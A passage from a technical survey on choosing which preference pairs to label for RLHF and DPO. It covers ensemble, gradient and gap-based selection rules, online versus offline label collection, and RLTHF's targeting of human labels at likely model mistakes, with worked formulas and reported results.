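It is zero for the pair on which the models agree and (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.125 for the other pair.

Suppose a person labels both pairs and picks A each time. On the pair where all four models predicted 0.5, the label fits each model equally well, so it gives no reason to trust one over another. On the pair where they disagreed, the label supports the models that predicted 0.9 and 0.8. If all four models started out equally credible, weighting each by the probability it gave to A raises the combined prediction for that pair from 0.5 to 0.75.

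Statisticians call the noise in people's choices aleatoric uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble rules are meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, but they can miss some of it. If the four models learned from the same data, they may all predict 0.5 because that data didn't cover the topic.

Ensembles can also waste labels on near-duplicates. If the models disagree about one question on tax law, they will probably disagree about fifty similar ones. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore adds a second term to the score to favour prompts unlike those already in the training set.

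Training several complete reward models is expensive, so researchers use cheaper substitutes. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, run one model several times while randomly switching off some of its connections, a technique known as dropout. The spread of its outputs gives an upper estimate U and a lower estimate L of the probability that a response would beat one from the SFT model. Their rule selects the prompts with the largest value of

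α(x) = maxₐ U(x,a) − maxₐ L(x,a)

where a ranges over the candidate responses. For example, suppose one response to a prompt has a range of 0.4 to 0.9 and another has 0.6 to 0.7. The highest upper estimate is 0.9 and the highest lower estimate is 0.6, so α is 0.3. If the ranges were 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6, α would be only 0.1. The model would still be very unsure about the weaker response, but this would not matter because the other one is clearly better. The rule thus spends labels only on uncertainty that affects which response is best. Information-directed exploration also chooses comparisons by what a label could reveal, while the model keeps updating.

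### Gradient scores and experimental design

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, measure how far a comparison would push the model in a direction that earlier labels have not covered:

score(x,A,B) = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where g = ∇r̂(x,A) − ∇r̂(x,B)

The vector g is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. The matrix V is the sum of g gᵀ over every pair selected so far, so it shows which directions already have plenty of data.

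Suppose the gradient g has two components and V is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. A pair with g = (1, 0) scores √(1/10), or 0.32, and a pair with g = (0, 1) scores 1. Selecting the second pair raises the second entry of V to 2, so another pair with the same gradient would score only 0.71. This makes the rule less likely to select fifty versions of the same tax question.

The formula is close to those used in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements give the most precise estimates of unknown quantities. One standard criterion, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of V, which shrinks the range of parameter values that fit the data. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + score², so the highest-scoring pair increases it most. For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the full theory also weights each pair by p(1−p), where p is the predicted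 probability that people prefer A. That weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98. The ideal comparison therefore has an uncertain outcome and responses that differ in a way earlier labels have not covered. Lin and colleagues leave this weight out, so their score can be high for a pair whose outcome is almost certain.

In 2024, Das and colleagues proposed a selection method with a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. ActiveDPO instead uses gradients of the model being trained. Its guarantee applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and nobody has proved it for the transformers that language models use.

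Calculating a gradient for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of added parameters, 1% to 2% of the model's size, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, since otherwise the length of a response would affect its score.

### Experiments that found a gain

Muldrew and colleagues tested their rules on two models of about 0.8 billion parameters. One wrote positive completions for film reviews, and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates, averaged over nine runs, against the starting model's completions for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

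| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, choosing pairs by entropy and then margin did as well as random choice with a third fewer labels (512 instead of 768). Entropy alone was barely better than random choice. Consistent with the theory, the margin rule selected many pairs that the model had confidently ranked in the wrong order.

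Mehta and colleagues compared their rule with uniform random choice in eight combinations of model and dataset, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pairs and GPT-4o judged the results. Their rule generally performed better later in training, by more than 13% in the best cases, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could do only a few repeated runs. One dataset used questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with labels that ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Their rule made the model abstain more often when its answer would have been wrong, although it rarely abstained under either method.

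Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, selecting 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round. ActiveDPO produced responses with higher average rewards than random selection, Das and colleagues' method or Muldrew and colleagues' method. But the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final responses, so the experiment measured how well each method raised that model's scores. For Llama-2 on summaries, ActiveDPO ended about level with the other methods, and Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models.

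In their experiments, the margin rule did worse than random choice on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that large margins point to mistakes early on, when the model's rewards are inaccurate. As the model improves, it already ranks more of the large-margin pairs correctly, and it learns almost nothing from labels on these.

### Choosing pairs with a clear gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* chooses which answers to compare for each prompt, rather than which prompts to use. Thirty language models answer each prompt, and a rule picks two of the answers. Every prompt gets one comparison, so the saving comes from needing fewer prompts. To predict rewards, the method adds an ensemble of small networks to an existing reward model from Skywork. Each answer's score is the average of the networks' predictions, and their disagreement determines a range around that score.

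Suppose response A has a score between 2.5 and 3.5, B between 1 and 4, and C between −1.5 and −0.5. A rule called InfoMax selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. This is A and B, because the probability that A beats B could be anywhere from σ(2.5 − 4), or 18%, to σ(3.5 − 1), or 92%. DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest possible gap in scores. This is B and C, because B could beat C by as much as 4 − (−1.5) = 5.5. A third rule, DRTS, draws random scores from within the ranges and pairs the best response from one draw with the worst from another.

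For each rule, the table shows the average improvement of a language model trained with DPO across four benchmarks, and the improvement of a separate reward model on RewardBench 2. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the pair is chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain outcome) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaUCB (largest possible gap) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
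| DRTS (sampled best against sampled worst) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaQwen (large Qwen model against small one) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random ones. The paper therefore claims that these methods need as little as a sixth of the data. Over five runs, the gains were a little smaller (0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB) but still more than twice the gain from random pairs. More than half of DRTS's lead in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges the answers.

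The evidence for reward models is much weaker. The five-run averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single run with random pairs. Training needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection.

These results don't support the usual reason for selective labelling, which is that labels are most useful where the outcome is least certain. InfoMax, which selects those pairs, did worse than random choice for DPO. The successful rules choose pairs whose outcome is easy to predict. DeltaQwen did best and used no labels. It treats the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

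An easy comparison can still be useful, because the Skywork reward model may correctly rank B above C when the language model being trained does not. A clear gap gives DPO a cleaner example than two strong answers with a doubtful ranking. But if the outcome is so predictable, a model could probably supply the label too. Much of the gain may come from showing the language model a good answer next to a bad one, rather than from human judgement. The one-sixth figure also excludes the preference data used earlier to train the Skywork model.

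The preference for large gaps conflicts with *Alignment Data Map*, in which prompts with the most varied responses gave some of the worst results. The two studies drew their responses from different models. Both got good results when the preferred response was good, so the quality of that response may matter more than the size of the gap.

### A test in which random choice held its own

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule on newer models. The rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest reward margin. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on fresh responses, using prompts from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. Within each comparison, random and selective labelling had the same budget.

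The judges included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one from Skywork, the safety-focused Beaver-7B, and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. In each setting, the same judge supplied the labels and measured the win rate over the SFT model. Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the models were losing general ability.

They report 27 combinations of task, judge and model, mostly with three runs of each method. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and selection in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. But random choice won all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge:

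| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

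In two of the UltraFeedback cases, the model trained on selected pairs did not beat the SFT model. Selection had one advantage with GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, where benchmark accuracy rose slightly more for all three models.

Selecting which pairs to label sometimes seemed to prevent training from going badly wrong. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B trained with random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. The results with random pairs varied enormously between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed while others went normally. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar difference with DeBERTa.

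The win rate can be high despite such a collapse. In one Gemma run with the Beaver judge, responses initially averaged 206 characters. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

The stabilising effect did not appear on UltraFeedback, where random choice and selection each lost 9 to 10 points of accuracy in three of the nine combinations, though not always the same three. Selection may help when the model is fragile and the judge is weak, but a better judge would be a more direct solution.

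Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice. The extra time is a strong objection when a model supplies the labels cheaply, but it matters less when people do the labelling. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, less than a single human label at $0.67. A selection rule that reliably saved a third of the labels would easily pay for itself, so the lack of a consistent gain is the bigger problem.

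### Why selection failed and how far the result reaches

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models get most of what they need from pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts their style. If so, the models' own responses contain plenty of useful comparisons, and a random sample covers a wide range of them. Muldrew and colleagues used much smaller, older models, which probably had more basic mistakes left to find. Lin and colleagues' explanation for the failure on Llama-2 may also apply here, because a more accurate model has fewer confident errors among its large-margin pairs.

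The experiment tested only one selection rule, which does nothing to avoid choosing near-duplicates. It provides no direct evidence about ensembles, gradient scores or the gap-based rules in ActiveUltraFeedback. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the prompts came from only two datasets. Oh and colleagues note that selection might help even less at 70 billion parameters or more, but they did not test this.

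None of these studies paid people to label the pairs that a rule had selected. Using human labellers could change the results in either direction. Human labels cost more than computing, so even a small reduction in the number needed would be worthwhile. But GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when Muldrew and colleagues asked it twice, and OpenAI's human labellers agreed with one another much less often. A rule that favours closely matched responses would send people the pairs on which they disagree most and probably take longest to decide. RLTHF has the same problem because it leaves easy cases to a model and gives people the hard ones. A method could therefore reduce the number of labels by a third without saving any labelling time, particularly if the harder pairs need extra annotators.

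For a team with a modern model, random choice is the sensible default. The most promising alternative for DPO is to choose pairs in which one response is clearly better, though a model may be able to label many of those pairs. A team that wants to test a selection rule can spend half of an early batch on selected pairs and half on random ones, train a model on each half, and have people compare the two models' responses. It should record labelling hours as well as the number of labels. About 460 human comparisons would be enough to detect a difference like the one for Qwen3-1.7B, but could be too few to detect most of the gains that Muldrew and colleagues found.

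## Updating the model while labels arrive

The selection loop also retrains the model as labels arrive, which may save more labels than choosing the comparisons does. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combined frequent retraining with an ensemble that picks the pairs to label. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched conventional RLHF using 200,000, although a model rather than people supplied every label.

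### Why labels on old responses lose value

A reward model learns from the responses that people compared. Suppose the starting model often summarises the Reddit post about the first date without mentioning the beach. The reward model then learns from the labels to favour summaries that do mention it. Once the language model always includes the beach, people choose between summaries on finer points, which the old labels contain little information about. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model becomes unreliable at high rewards because the starting model wrote few responses that good. Bai and colleagues added comparisons of newer models' responses, which gave them many more examples at the top of the quality range. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the static dataset.

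Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, derived how many labels each approach needs in a simplified mathematical model:

offline: at least about C / ε²

on-policy: about max( R²/ε², C · ln(R/ε) )

Here ε is the acceptable error in the model's parameters, and R limits how far the ideal parameters can be from the starting ones. C measures how poorly the starting model's responses cover the differences that matter. It is 1 if those responses vary as much as the ideal model's in every relevant way, and 1,000 if they have only a thousandth of the ideal model's variance in some relevant way. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels offline and about 3,900 on-policy. The formulas omit constant factors, so these numbers are only illustrative. On-policy training needs fewer labels because each round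 produces a model whose responses cover the relevant differences better, which makes the next round's labels more informative.

Kim and colleagues' experiments do not measure this saving, because their on-policy runs also received more labels. After one on-policy round, Llama-3-8B had a length-corrected win rate of 39.8% on AlpacaEval. After three rounds, each with new labels, it reached 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes over a single set of labels.

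New responses can help even without new human labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained some language models directly on stored preference pairs. For others, they trained a preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge the language model's new responses. The models that learned from new responses did better on all four datasets for a given amount of change from the SFT model. The models trained directly on the stored pairs were better at recognising which of two responses was preferred, but wrote worse responses.

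Asghari and colleagues' offline baseline already has this advantage. Its language model trains on its own new responses, and the reward model scores them. Only the labelled responses are old. The tenfold saving was therefore measured against a stronger baseline than DPO on stored pairs.

### Four schedules

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways to collect labels and train on them:

| Schedule | Model that writes the labelled responses | When training happens | Choice of pair |
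|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | From scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current model | After every batch of 64 labels | Random, from 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model | After every batch of 64 labels | The pair on which the ensemble disagrees most |

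Periodic retraining resembles what developers have done with human labellers. It works better at shorter intervals, but each refresh retrains both models on all the labels collected so far. The online schedules avoid this by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

### One round of information-directed exploration

The language model is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma that has been through SFT. The reward model starts from the same network, with a small head on top that converts the network's internal representation of a response into a score. For information-directed exploration, Asghari and colleagues added 100 more heads. Each combines a trained network with a fixed random one, so the heads initially give different scores. Because all the heads share the large network underneath, they add well under 5% to its size.

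A round has six steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts from the current language model.
2. For each prompt, have the 100 heads predict the outcome of all 120 possible pairs, and send the pair with the largest variance in predicted choice for a label.
3. Update the main reward model on the 64 labels.
4. Update each of the 100 heads separately on the same labels, leaving the shared network unchanged.
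5. Update the language model on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, using the reward model's predictions.
6. Sample 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which need no labels, and update the language model on the best against the worst and the second-best against the second-worst.

One prompt in the study asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and labelling it would be almost useless. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in substance.

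In steps 5 and 6, the language model also learns from pairs with a clear gap. This may explain why uncertain pairs helped here, whereas the InfoMax rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* did worse than random choice for DPO. In that experiment, DPO trained the language model directly on the uncertain pairs. Here they mainly improve the reward model, which can then rank clearer pairs for the language model.

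In the language-model update, the basic training signal for a response is p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that it beats the other response. If p is 0.7, the better response gets a signal of 0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. With this signal, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

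signal = p − ½ + ε

If ε were 0.02, the two signals would be 0.22 and −0.18. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues do not explain in detail why the nudge works. One possibility is that making the worse response less likely shifts probability towards text the model has not sampled and the reward model has not scored. The nudge would counteract this by slightly favouring the responses the model writes.

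A second safeguard penalises the language model for changing too quickly. The penalty pulls the model towards a running average of its own recent parameters, whereas standard RLHF pulls it towards the fixed SFT model.

### Which uncertainty a label should reduce

Comparing two uncertain responses can still yield little useful information. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this with three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. Some exploration methods favour answers whose reward might be high. If such a method has not yet tried the good answer, it may keep comparing the two bad ones with each other because their rewards relative to the good one are still uncertain. These comparisons do not reduce that uncertainty, since they never include the good answer.

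Li and Yan prove that one such method can stay at least 0.5 below the best possible result for e^(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model. This happens with a probability of at least 16%. If r/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing new answers with the reference model's can also fail when the reference model is poor, because the new answer nearly always wins and the label provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare answers from the current and previous models, so the standard of comparison rises during training. They prove that the total shortfall from the best result grows more slowly than the number of rounds, without the exponential delay. The proof covers a fixed list of answers with no prompts, which is far simpler than a language model.

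Asghari and colleagues' rule avoids the mistake in the three-answer example because it measures uncertainty about the comparison itself. It could still use a label on two mediocre responses whose order doesn't matter much. Sampling all 16 responses from the current model limits this waste, since they are at least responses the model is likely to write.

### The tenfold result and who judged it

Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and measured win rates against the SFT model on 1,000 other prompts. At Google's list price of $0.67 per label, 200,000 labels would cost $134,000 and 20,000 would cost $13,400. The method generates 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels, while the offline method generates four per label, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The saving in labels therefore does not require generating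 more text.

In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied the choices instead of people. It is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, so its preferences should be hard for the smaller reward model to copy exactly. Its choices were also random to a realistic degree, because it drew each one from a predicted probability. However, it calculated those probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the smaller reward model also assumes, and human choices may fit that formula less well.

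The same simulator also scored the final models, so a method that learned the simulator's quirks faster would get a higher win rate even if people saw no improvement. In one example, the offline model answered a question about walking speed incorrectly and the new model answered it correctly, but a single example cannot rule out this possibility.

Other researchers would find the result hard to check, because Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce it and the prompts come from an internal collection. They also developed all four methods by trial and error, so uneven tuning could explain part of the gap.

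### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, with 1 million labels under their method matching 1 billion offline. They fitted the following curve separately to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b determines how quickly the share of losses shrinks as n grows. Ten times as many labels reduce that share by 21% if b is 0.1 and by 40% if b is 0.22.

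To find when two methods perform equally well, set their curves equal:

(n₁/a₁)^(b₁) = (n₀/a₀)^(b₀)

The subscript 1 stands for information-directed exploration and 0 for offline training. The equation makes n₀ proportional to n₁ raised to the power b₁/b₀. Going from 20,000 labels to 1 million multiplies n₁ by 50, while going from 200,000 to 1 billion multiplies n₀ by 5,000. The projection therefore implies

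b₁/b₀ = ln 5,000 / ln 50 ≈ 2.2

If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at ten no matter how many labels a team collected. The table shows how much the projection depends on the ratio of the exponents. Every row assumes that 20,000 labels match 200,000.

| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels needed to match 1 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
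| 2.0 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 |

The tenfold gain is an experimental result, but the thousandfold gain is a guess based on two slopes, and a modest error in either could change it several times over. The guess also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts, and that both methods' win rates keep climbing towards 100%. If information-directed exploration levelled off sooner, the gain would be smaller. If offline training levelled off first, no number of offline labels would match the new method, and the ratio would be meaningless.

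### What updating adds and what pair selection adds

All three alternatives beat offline training in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, and information-directed exploration did best. The tenfold figure applies to the complete method, so it combines the benefits of updating the model and selecting pairs. Comparing online training with information-directed exploration is a fairly clean test of pair selection, because the two update their models in nearly the same way.

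Online training differs from offline training in more than when the model is updated. Only the online methods use the affirmative nudge, and they train the language model on more pairs per label. Results for the periodic schedule at 20,000 labels don't isolate the effect of updating either, because its first refresh comes after 25,600 labels and until then it collects the same kind of data as the offline schedule. A team that retrained every 2,000 labels might get much of the benefit with simpler methods.

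In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how often the model that writes the training responses needs refreshing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. On ordinary user requests, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.3% to 38.3% when all the responses came from the starting model. It reached 60.1% with a refresh after every training step, 60.7% with one every five steps and 59.4% with one every ten. In mathematics, a refresh every 100 steps did as well as one every step. These results suggest that frequent refreshes help a great deal but that the responses can be slightly out of date. They do not show how many human labels refreshing saves, because a reward model or an answer checker judged the responses and the experiment did not limit the number of judgements.

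In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), working outside Google, compared selection in several methods that all update the model online. Online DPO labels random pairs. SEA, a method from 2024, uses an ensemble to choose pairs and adds some model-made labels. AERO also uses the ensemble to decide which prompts need an outside label, and labels the rest itself. The table gives final length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, with the number of outside labels in brackets.

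| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

For Llama-3-8B, online DPO with random pairs accounts for about three-quarters of the total improvement. Selection and model-made labels add the rest and also reduce the number of outside labels. SEA reached a 40.6% win rate with 9,300 labels and AERO reached it with 6,600, while online DPO reached about the same rate with 38,400. That is a four- to sixfold reduction in labels, but it comes from a single run of each method.

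To isolate the effect of selection, Singhal and colleagues sent prompts for outside labels at random, at AERO's average rate, and kept everything else the same. On Llama-3.2-1B, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher win rate than random choice at every label budget, averaged over three runs. The labels came from a reward model that always labels the same pair the same way, so this study did not test selection with inconsistent human choices either. But a separate model judged AlpacaEval, so the result is less circular than Asghari and colleagues' win rates.

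### Why random choice can still win with DPO

Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from selective labelling, but their random baseline also updated the model as labels arrived. Their result is therefore evidence against one way of choosing pairs, not against online updating. Much of the tenfold gain could come from updating.

The selection methods also differ. Oh and colleagues' rule left out low-entropy prompts and had no ensemble to separate noise from lack of knowledge. Asghari and colleagues label one pair for every prompt, so selection does not change the mix of subjects. AERO similarly keeps most of the prompts it does not send for outside labels, because the ensemble labels them.

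A separate reward model also makes each label more useful. In Oh and colleagues' setup, a label trains the language model only on the pair it belongs to, whereas in Asghari and colleagues' method it improves a reward model that then ranks many other pairs, including responses to prompts that nobody labelled. When Asghari and colleagues tried online training without a reward model, it performed better than offline training but much worse than their main online method.

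AERO uses DPO to update language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback prompts, much as Oh and colleagues did in some of their experiments. Neither DPO nor the strength of modern models can therefore fully explain why selection failed. The ensemble reward model is a more likely reason for the difference, though none of these studies tested both selection rules in the same system.

A team that trains a reward model anyway has more reason to try selective labelling than one that uses only DPO, because adding ensemble heads to the reward model takes little extra compute.

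### Running the loop with people

Updating after every 64 labels means about 313 updates for 20,000 labels. If ten annotators take five minutes per comparison, the labelling takes 1,667 hours of work, or about four weeks for the team. If everyone waits five minutes for each update, that adds 260 paid hours. Slow annotators add to the delay, because a batch is complete only when its last label arrives.

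Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest a way to avoid most of the waiting. Their runs on user requests used about 32 prompts per step, so a refresh every ten steps means one about every 320 comparisons. People could label one group of 320 while the model trains on the previous group and writes responses for the next. Ten annotators would finish a group in under three hours. The responses would always be slightly out of date, but probably not enough to matter.

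Projects with human annotators have usually updated their models much more slowly, in weekly rounds like Anthropic's. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Meta kept using 1.5 million older open-source comparisons throughout Llama 2's training. Weekly rounds leave time to review labels and correct the instructions. With updates every few hours, several people would have to judge and check each comparison before the next update, or mistakes would enter both models. Vendors would also need to supply a steady number of annotators every day, instead of one large batch a week.

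Companies with a popular product can collect feedback from users instead. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, produces a new version of its Composer model every five hours from billions of tokens of user interactions. For its Tab model, which suggests code as people type, Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This speed requires software that records what users do, a pipeline that turns those records into rewards, and a fast way to release new versions. It also means users try each version before the company knows how well it works.

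The amount of computing also grows with the number of responses the model generates. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reduced it by choosing prompts before generating responses. Their method groups similar prompts, tries a few from each group, and then draws more from the groups where the model most often favours the wrong response. It cut computing to about a third with comparable results. A reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment did not show that the method reduces human work.

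## Letting a model label the easy cases and people the hard ones

A language model can label a thousand comparisons for less than the price of a hundred human labels, but some of its labels will be wrong. Simply pooling human and synthetic data did not help in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments. People might use their time better if they judged only the comparisons that the model probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), describes a way to find these comparisons. They report that human labels on 6% to 7% of the data did as well as human labels on all of it, although a reward model had altered the human labels they used.

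### How RLTHF finds likely mistakes

A language model first labels every pair. Its prompt describes the task, lists the criteria for a good response and may include a few examples. The procedure then trains a reward model on all these labels, including the wrong ones, and measures how well the reward model's scores fit each label:

gap = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

"Chosen" here means the response the language model picked. With a gap of −2, the reward model gives the label only a 12% chance of being right.

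A reward model can contradict some of its training labels because it has to fit thousands of them with a single scoring function. Suppose the language model usually chooses summaries that cover a post's main point, but once chose one that missed it. The reward model will probably score that summary lower than the rejected one, which makes the score gap negative.

Xu and colleagues sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. On a graph, the gaps typically fall steeply at first, level off, and fall steeply again at the end. Three points divide this curve:

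- The elbow is where the first steep fall ends. The labels before it are mostly right.
- The knee is where the last steep fall begins. The labels after it are much less reliable.
- The reflection point is where the gap is the exact negative of the gap at the elbow. If the gap at the elbow is 2, the reflection point is at −2.

The procedure automatically reverses every label beyond the reflection point, because the reward model's scores strongly contradict these labels. People start at the reflection point and work back towards the knee. The scores also cast doubt on the labels there, but not strongly enough to reverse them automatically.

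### Six rounds on 10,000 pairs

By default, Xu and colleagues run the procedure on a random quarter of the data, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round. For a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the procedure runs on 2,500 pairs, and people label 100 of them per round.

Suppose the elbow comes after the 500th pair, at a gap of 2. The knee comes after the 2,000th pair, and the gap reaches −2 after the 2,450th. The first round would then go as follows:

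1. GPT-4o labels all 2,500 pairs, and the team trains a reward model on the labels.
2. The procedure reverses the labels on the last 50 pairs.
3. People label the 100 pairs before those, from the 2,351st to the 2,450th.
4. The team builds a new training set from the human labels and the most reliable model-made ones.
5. It trains a new reward model on this set, uses it to score all 2,500 pairs again, and starts the next round.

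Two settings control the new training set. The back-off ratio determines how many of the doubtful pairs between the elbow and the knee to leave out. Xu and colleagues define it only as how far to back off from the knee, so this example assumes that a ratio of 60% removes the 60% of those pairs nearest the knee, leaving 600 of the 1,500. The amplification ratio is the number of copies made of each human label. Without copying, the 100 human labels would have little influence beside more than a thousand model-made ones. With four copies of each, the training set has 1,550 examples: 500 pairs from before the elbow, the 600 remaining doubtful pairs, 50 reversed pairs and 400 copies of human labels.

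As the labels get cleaner, the schedule lets in more of the middle region:

| Round | Back-off ratio | Human labels so far | Copies in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 60% | 200 | 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 300 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 40% | 400 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 20% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 10% | 600 | 2,400 |

After six rounds, people have labelled 600 pairs, which is 24% of the quarter and 6% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then labels all 10,000 pairs for DPO. At $0.67 each, the human labels cost $402, compared with $6,700 if people labelled every pair. Having GPT-4o label the quarter would add $150 even at the older GPT-4 price that Lee and colleagues calculated.

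With the same number of human labels, runs on a half or a quarter of the data did better than runs on the full dataset. Runs on an eighth did not reach the same accuracy because the pairs were not varied enough.

### Accuracy and win rates

On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained only on GPT-4o's labels agreed with the human labels in a separate test set 74.7% of the time. RLTHF raised this to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data. On the Reddit summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the data. When Xu and colleagues used these reward models to label the full datasets and trained new ones on those labels, agreement reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on the Reddit summaries.

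On HH-RLHF, RLTHF's improvement per human label was 15.9 times as large as the improvement from adding the same number of labels at random. On the summaries, it was 5.3 times as large. RLTHF also made up for a weaker starting model. GPT-4o mini began 2.6 and 5.6 points behind GPT-4o on the two datasets, but the gap fell to less than half a point once people had labelled 10% of the data.

Xu and colleagues then used each set of labels to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the SFT model on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

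| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit, starting from GPT-4o | Reddit, starting from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
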